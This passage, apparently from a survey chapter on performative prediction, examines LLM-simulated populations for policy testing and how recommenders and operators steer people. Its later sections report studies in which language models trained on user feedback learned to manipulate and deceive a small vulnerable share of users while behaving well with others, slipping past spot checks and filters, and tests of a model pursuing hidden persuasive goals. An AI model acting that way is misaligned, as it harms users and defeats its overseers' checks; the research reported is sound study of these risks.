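| 128 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 90.0% |

Workers finished adjusting to a new tax within about 120 steps, so longer years brought no further benefit. The shorter runs also had fewer steps in total, which may explain part of the difference.

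In the main comparison, the planner's taxes raised simulated welfare by 93% over the actual US schedule, and a schedule based on Saez's approach raised it by 114%. The Saez schedule also did better in a simpler test with three brackets, although the abstract claims that the planner improves on Saez. Karten and colleagues found the Saez schedules by adjusting the planner's solution, which gave those schedules an advantage.

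The gain of 93% also depends on an invented penalty. In this version, the language model's output determined whether each worker was satisfied with her taxes, and dissatisfaction lowered her utility. The researchers set the penalty so that getting a single bracket wrong would halve a worker's utility. One persona, an entrepreneur, regards higher taxes as "a punishment for success". The US schedule may therefore have done badly partly because of how the researchers wrote the personas and set the penalty.

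The prompts also partly shaped the workers' reactions. One included a hint that a worker's utility had fallen because she reduced her hours, and that she needed to work more. A model that follows this hint will find the hours that maximise the formula, but that is no evidence that a real entrepreneur would.

Another simulation gave a different ranking. In *TaxAgent*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) simulated 50 households for 120 months with a different language model, and their planner beat the Saez formula. Having no taxes led to the lowest productivity in their simulation, but always to the highest in *The AI Economist*. Wang and colleagues count average wealth as productivity, which may explain some of the disagreement. A finance ministry would still get opposite advice from the two simulations, and neither contains data on how real taxpayers react.

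### Comparing simulations with records

Other researchers have checked language-model agents against real behaviour. Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026), in *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, predicted how people in the United Arab Emirates moved around during the Covid pandemic. They gave a language model ten personas, a date and a score for how strict the government's restrictions were, and asked how likely each persona was to go to work, visit a park and so on. They then used a year of Google's mobility data to convert the answers into predicted changes in mobility, and tested the predictions on ten later dates.

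The comparison was with gradient boosting, a standard statistical method that combines many small decision trees. These are the typical errors, in percentage points:

| Category | Gradient boosting | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Workplaces | 70.5 | 7.6 |
| Shops and recreation | 23.2 | 14.4 |
| Parks | 28.1 | 18.9 |
| Groceries and pharmacies | 28.3 | 45.7 |
| Public transport | 38.7 | 52.6 |
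| Homes | 6.1 | 15.4 |
| Average | 32.5 | 25.8 |

The simulated people had a 20.7% lower error on average, but only because the statistical method failed badly on workplaces. Without that category, the simulated people would have an average error of 29.4, compared with 24.9 for gradient boosting. Koaik and colleagues suggest that language models do better when people make a deliberate decision about a policy, and worse when they follow a routine. That is plausible, but six categories in one country are too few to establish it.

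The simulation's accuracy depended heavily on the conversion step. Without it, the error was 78.3, far higher than with gradient boosting. So the simulation still needed records of how people had behaved under earlier restrictions, and a new kind of policy might require a different conversion.

In *PolicySim*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) simulated users of a social network to find better ways of recommending posts. They trained a language model on Twitter data from 2020, and it chose the same action as real users, such as posting or replying, 65.6% of the time, compared with 60.6% for the same model without the training and 36.1% for random choices. They also gave the simulated users news about the US Supreme Court's 2022 decision to end the constitutional right to abortion. Average opinion among the simulated users fell and then rose. The researchers call this path "expected", but they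 didn't compare it with opinion polls.

In the simulation, Huang and colleagues' recommendation policy raised the share of interactions between people with opposing views from 4% to 56% and made posts less toxic. It also moved average opinion from 0.01 to 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1, towards support for anti-abortion laws, although nobody had set that as a goal. They didn't test the policy on real users, but an operator could still learn from the result to watch for such a shift.

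### Why matching the past isn't enough

An accurate copy of how people behave now can be wrong about how they will react to a new policy. Two simulated populations may match a country's incomes equally well, even though people's elasticity is 0.25 in one and 1 in the other. If G is 0 and a is 2, Saez's formula gives a best tax rate of 67% for the first and 33% for the second. Census data can't show which population is more realistic, because they describe incomes under the existing taxes. This is the Lucas critique again, and it applies to *LLM Economist*, where the simulated workers match US incomes but nobody has checked their reactions. It applies equally to agents that reproduce survey answers, which Koaik and colleagues cite as evidence that language models contain useful knowledge of human behaviour.

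A language model's training data may also include the outcome it is asked to predict. Koaik and colleagues kept their test dates separate from the data they used for the conversion. But Google released the language model years after the pandemic, and the prompts included the date, so the model may have drawn on records of what people did in late 2021 instead of predicting it from the restrictions. The same doubt applies when a model reproduces a famous experiment whose results are in textbooks. Testing the model on events that happened after its training data ends would avoid this problem.

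Simulated people may also be too alike. *LLM Economist* uses one model for all 100 workers and matches characteristics such as age and occupation separately, so the combinations of characteristics are only approximate. In the pandemic study, using one persona instead of ten raised the average error from 25.8 to 32.2. Ten personas still leave out rare people, who often matter most for gaming. If one person in 50 exploits every loophole, ten randomly chosen personas have an 82% chance of including no such person.

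A policy can perform badly if the simulated people vary too little, even when their average reaction is right. In the one-behaviour example from the Kenyan study, a policy with weight w had an error of (1 − w)² + w⁴, where the second term came from differences in people's gaming ability. If the simulated people had only a tenth of the real variance, the operator would choose a weight of 0.87 instead of 0.59 and expect an error of 0.07. The real error would be 0.59, about twice the error the operator could have achieved with the correct variance.

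### What a convincing test would look like

The common-pool experiments come closest to a good test, since researchers used the imitation players to predict the effect of a rule before people played under it. For a real policy, researchers could publish their predictions, the exact model and the prompts before the change takes effect, so that they couldn't adjust them afterwards. Ideally, the operator would first introduce the policy for a randomly chosen part of the population.

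The predictions should be tested against a simple elasticity estimate. Suppose a city plans to raise a charge for driving into the centre by 20%. After an earlier rise of 10%, traffic fell by 3%, so the simple estimate is a fall of 6%. A simulation predicts 9%, and traffic actually falls by 7%. The simulation got the direction right, but the simple estimate was closer and takes almost no work. The simulation could still be useful if it correctly predicted something the estimate can't, such as which drivers would switch to the bus and which would drive at night instead.

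One success would prove little, because a simulation that was only as good as the simple estimate would still have an even chance of winning any single comparison. Its chance of winning five in a row would be about 3%. Some of the changes tested should be unlike anything in the past, because those are the cases where an operator most needs a simulation and a simple estimate is least reliable. Asking experts is another simple alternative that a simulation ought to beat, and the survey about Kenyan phone use suggests that this would not be hard.

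Karten, Wang, Huang, Koaik and their colleagues didn't test their simulations this way. Until someone does, an operator can reasonably use simulated people to look for loopholes and to discard policies that fail even in simulation. The operator should then try the remaining policies on small, randomly chosen groups of real people before relying on any of the simulation's numbers.

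## When does steering serve the operator instead of the people steered?

An operator that can predict people's reactions can use this to help them or to profit at their expense. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways an operator can reduce its losses: *learning*, which fits the policy to people as they are, and *steering*, which moves people to where they are easier to predict or more profitable.

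Suppose a video service predicts whether a viewer will choose news or comedy next. She chooses news 60% of the time, so the service can be right 60% of the time just by learning her taste and predicting news. If it fills her home page with news until she chooses it 90% of the time, the same prediction is right 90% of the time. Performative risk measures only the errors that remain, so the service gets as much credit for narrowing her taste as for understanding it. In the biased-coin example, exaggerating the forecast also reduced error by steering the outcome.

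### How much can an operator change?

In *Performative Power* (2022), Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner propose a way to measure how far an operator can steer. An operator's *performative power* is the largest average change it could cause in people's data by switching to another policy that it might adopt:

P = max over policies f of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here z(u) is a person's data under the current policy, z_f(u) is her data under policy f, and dist measures how much the two differ. Whoever applies the definition has to decide which policies, people and changes to consider.

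In the coin example with μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, suppose a bank uses the stable policy, θ = 0.133, but could choose any θ from 0 to ½. Switching to ½ would change each borrower's chance of repayment by 0.25 × 0.367, or about 9 percentage points, while switching to 0 would change it by only about 3 points. The bank's power over repayment is therefore about 0.09.

Hardt and colleagues proved that an operator that fits its existing data comes within 4KP of the lowest possible performative risk, where K is again the most the loss can change when a record moves by one unit. An operator without power can therefore gain nothing by steering. For operators with some power, the bound can be very loose. In the coin example it is 0.37, more than the bank's entire error.

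Competition can reduce an operator's power. In the earlier lending example, a loan was worth 50 points of effort, so the bank's most accurate cut-off was 650, 50 points above the lowest qualified applicant. Now suppose another lender offers everyone a loan worth 40% as much, or 20 points. Applicants will raise their scores by at most 30 points to get the bank's loan instead, so the bank's most accurate cut-off falls to 630.

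In the model by Hardt and colleagues, two firms with identical services have no power in equilibrium. This result assumes that people always choose the better offer and that neither firm adopts a policy that loses money. Personalisation increases the operator's power, because the operator can ask each person to do as much as she is willing to.

An operator can also have a lot of power over people without harming them, as when a navigation app keeps thousands of drivers off a flooded road.

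### Measuring power over clicks

An investigator doesn't have to test every policy, because performative power is a maximum and the effect of any one change gives a lower limit on it. Hardt and colleagues use a 2015 study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam, who compared advertisements that narrowly won the top slot with others that narrowly missed it. Moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per view to a base of 0.0233, an increase of about 21%. The search company's power over clicks is therefore at least 0.0048 per view, if the advertisements one person sees don't affect what others click.

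The effect on ordinary search results is much larger. For *An engine not a camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt built a browser extension that rearranged Google and Bing results before the user saw them. It picked a random arrangement for each search and reused it if the user repeated the search. It recorded the position of each click but not what people searched for. The researchers recruited 85 people they trusted and collected data for five months. After discarding each person's first four days and any pages the extension couldn't read reliably, they had 45,625 clicks, almost all on Google.

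The top Google result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension moved it down one place. This table shows how much of its traffic the top result lost under different arrangements.

| Change to the page | Clicks lost by the top result |
|---|---|
| Moved down one place | 44% |
| Moved down two places | More than half |
| Shopping box shown | 23% |
| Advertisements and shopping box shown | 44% |
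| Moved down one place, shopping box shown | 53% |
| Moved down one place, advertisements and shopping box shown | 66% |

The last four rows compare pages with and without the extra elements, and cover only searches where Google would normally show a shopping box. Those searches produced 3.2% of the clicks, so the estimates are less certain. The participants weren't a representative sample, but the European Commission had found a similar effect in Britain when a result moved down two places.

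Whichever result came first got the most clicks on average, so a search engine that judged its ranking by clicks alone could find support for several different orders. Google's usual order still seemed to reflect relevance, because its top result got more clicks in first place than its second or third result did when moved there.

The European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own price-comparison service over rivals. To show how the experiment could inform such a case, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a rival that gets 80% of its search traffic from Google, with 70% of those clicks arriving while it is ranked first or second. If demotion removes about 53% of the clicks from those two positions, a figure set cautiously to allow for the second position, Google controls 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the rival's search traffic. The 70% is an assumption, so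 the calculation illustrates the method but doesn't measure the damage in the real case.

The experiment also measured only how people respond to one page at a time. If a search engine kept giving people worse results, they might switch to another. The Commission's investigation included an experiment on Bing that had to end after a week because the changes made the results noticeably worse.

### Learning to change people without being told to

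An operator may steer people without intending to. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike studied systems that improve their performance by changing their own future inputs. They showed that training a system only for immediate results, such as the next click, can fail to prevent this if another process selects among systems by their performance over a longer period.

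Suppose a company runs several versions of a recommender, each trained only to win the next click, and copies the most successful version every four weeks. One version gets clicks on 50% of its recommendations every week. Another happens to show posts that make people more impulsive, and it gets 48% in the first week and 55% in each of the next three, for an average of about 53%. The company copies the second version, although nobody asked for a system that changes its users.

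Krueger and colleagues found this effect in small artificial tests and in a simulated recommendation service. They reduced it by regularly moving each learner to a different group of users, so that the learner didn't benefit from the changes it had caused. The experiments show that training for immediate results isn't a complete safeguard, but they don't measure how often real recommenders change people in this way.

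The incentive is more direct when an operator trains a system for long-term engagement. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2022) argue that such a system can increase engagement by giving people tastes that are easier to satisfy. They trained a model of how preferences change on records of past behaviour, then used it to estimate a new recommender's effect on preferences before deployment. In simulations, they could penalise unwanted shifts and still keep users engaged. As with any response model, the estimate may be wrong if the new recommender is very different from those in the records.

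### Which preferences should count?

To decide whether a shift is unwanted, someone has to choose whose judgement counts when the person's own judgement has changed. Suppose a reader rates a day of balanced news at 6 out of 10 and a day of angry posts at 2. After one day of angry posts, her tastes change, and she rates angry posts at 9 and balanced news at 3. These are the total ratings for ten days of each:

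| Whose taste counts | Balanced news | Angry posts |
|---|---|---|
| Hers on each day | 60 | 83 |
| Hers at the start | 60 | 20 |
| Hers at the end | 60 | 90 |

Judging by her original taste protects her from being moved from balanced news to angry posts. But it could also block a move from familiar pop songs to difficult music that she grows to love, which many people would welcome. The ratings could be exactly the same in both cases, and then any formula that uses only those ratings would have to treat the two changes the same way.

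An operator could require both her earlier and her later self to approve of a change. This would rule out the angry posts, but also the music. The operator could instead compare her with the person she would have become without the system. But nobody can observe that person, and she might have developed a habit she would have wanted help avoiding.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues (2024) compared eight standards and found that each either allowed some undesirable influence or was too cautious to allow some beneficial influence. This result doesn't rule out a better standard or make all influence equally acceptable. An operator may do better by also asking the reader which changes she wants, because her ratings of individual posts don't contain that information.

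### Language models that seek approval

Language models trained on user feedback face the same incentive. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and colleagues trained models to get positive feedback from simulated users, such as in therapy-like conversations. The models learned to manipulate users who rewarded manipulation. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

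Such behaviour is easy to miss. If 2% of users are vulnerable, an operator that checks 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none of them. Further safety training, or using another model to filter out bad answers, helped in some tests but led to subtler manipulation in others. The study used simulated users and models that are now old, so it shows what this kind of training can cause, but not how current products behave.

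In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on real people. They define manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for instance by misrepresenting facts or exploiting a bias. Rational persuasion, by contrast, gives people evidence they can examine and reject.

Nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India covered public policy, finance and health. Some participants talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. Others talked to a model with a hidden goal but instructions not to deceive them or invent information. A control group read cards that also favoured one side. Everyone reported their beliefs before and after, then decided whether to act on them, including with money.

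The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, but the effects differed between subjects and countries. The number of manipulative tactics it used didn't consistently predict how much people changed. An operator that only counts suspicious phrases may therefore misjudge a model's influence. Measuring only changes in belief isn't enough either, because good evidence changes beliefs too.

Strong influence doesn't require manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues describe two 2025 studies in which language models persuaded people mainly by giving them facts. In one, the amount of factual detail mattered more than personalisation or model size. An operator could still steer people with accurate facts by leaving out those that support the other side.

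### Operators that deceive or exploit

An operator can also show people one policy, which they react to, and make its decisions with another. In *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026) proved that the best such pair never has a higher risk for the operator than the best honest policy. Under standard assumptions about the loss, the risk is strictly lower whenever that honest policy isn't stable.

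In the coin example, the best honest policy has an error of 0.230. If the bank could tell borrowers that one group was certain to repay and the other certain to default, while privately using accurate forecasts, its error would fall to 0.199. The weaker group would then repay 27.5% of the time instead of 35%. This assumes that borrowers keep believing the public scores, which they might not if the scores were often badly wrong.

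An operator that fears being caught has a reason to keep its two policies similar. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues proved that this limits how much the operator can gain, but they argue that the limit doesn't protect people adequately, because the operator decides how much risk to accept. People also can't easily leave when the decision concerns credit, work or insurance.

A leader can also exploit software agents that learn from experience. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş, 2026) studies a leader that knows how such a follower learns and takes advantage of its outdated beliefs. The paper proves that under certain conditions the leader can earn more than it could from any fixed commitment, at the follower's expense. The proof assumes that the leader knows both sides' payoffs and can see the follower's records.

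In simulations, the leader did worse on average than an honest leader in randomly generated games and slightly better in security games. In a game designed to meet the proof's conditions, it gained about 55,000 over 200,000 rounds, with payoffs of at most 1 per round. When the follower checked for sudden changes in its rewards, the leader lost about 500 compared with honest play. But another standard learning rule, which chooses partly at random, did not reliably protect the follower.

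### Five ways to limit steering

A regulator could restrict the policies an operator may use, for example by forbidding a search engine from ranking its own services by different rules. Having fewer options can't increase the operator's performative power, and usually reduces it. A restriction also rules out useful policies, which is the main objection to it. Capping the cut-off in the earlier bank example, for instance, would spare qualified applicants effort but cause more mistakes. The regulator can reply that accuracy isn't the only aim, and it can allow exceptions for policies that demonstrably help people. It can also require a trial whenever a change is likely to have a large effect, so it doesn't have to foresee every harmful policy. The browser experiment shows that outsiders can measure some of these effects without the company's help.

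Another option is to penalise the change itself. The operator would then minimise

(performative risk) + λ × (size of the change in people),

where λ sets how much the change matters. In the coin example, let the size of the change be the square of the shift in a borrower's chance of repayment. With λ = 8, the bank's best policy shifts that chance by 2.5 percentage points instead of 5, and its error rises from 0.230 to 0.235. But a penalty like this discourages a patient's recovery as much as a gambler's addiction. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 method partly answers this by penalising only shifts outside a range that people have judged safe. Someone still has to choose that range, and the operator has to predict the shifts correctly.

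Disclosing a policy would let people see what it rewards and challenge it. Disclosure can also invite gaming, though the Kenyan experiment suggests that operators can reduce the harm from gaming by anticipating it. The work on deceptive deployment shows that a published policy doesn't protect people if the operator uses a different one. An auditor can check for this by comparing real decisions with those the published policy would have made. The auditor needs access to the decisions, and the comparison is harder when each person sees a different page.

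Asking for consent seems to respect people's differing wishes. Someone who downloads an app to stop smoking wants it to change her, while someone who opens a news app may not. But a person's consent means little if she would lose a loan or a job by refusing, or if the system has already changed what she wants. An operator can partly address these problems by asking before it starts steering, naming the change it intends, and offering the same service without steering. It can also ask again after she has spent time away from the system. Her consent still can't cover effects on other people, such as the residents of a street onto which an app diverts traffic.

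Finally, the people affected could choose the objective. Koster and colleagues did something similar by training a planner to win the votes of the players it governed. A majority can use such a vote to exploit a minority, as the poorer players could when the planner was trained on rational agents. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum can limit this. The operator may also influence what people vote for, so it would be safer to hold the vote before deployment and repeat it with people who haven't yet used the system.

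Even without a vote, people can organise to change what a policy learns. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that such a group has more to gain when the operator's predictions have more influence. Suppose a recommendation brings a song 200 extra listeners, and a group of musicians coordinates changes to its data so that the platform recommends 80% of their songs. If the changes don't otherwise affect the songs' appeal, each song gains 160 listeners on average. If nobody followed the platform's recommendations, the same campaign would gain them nothing.
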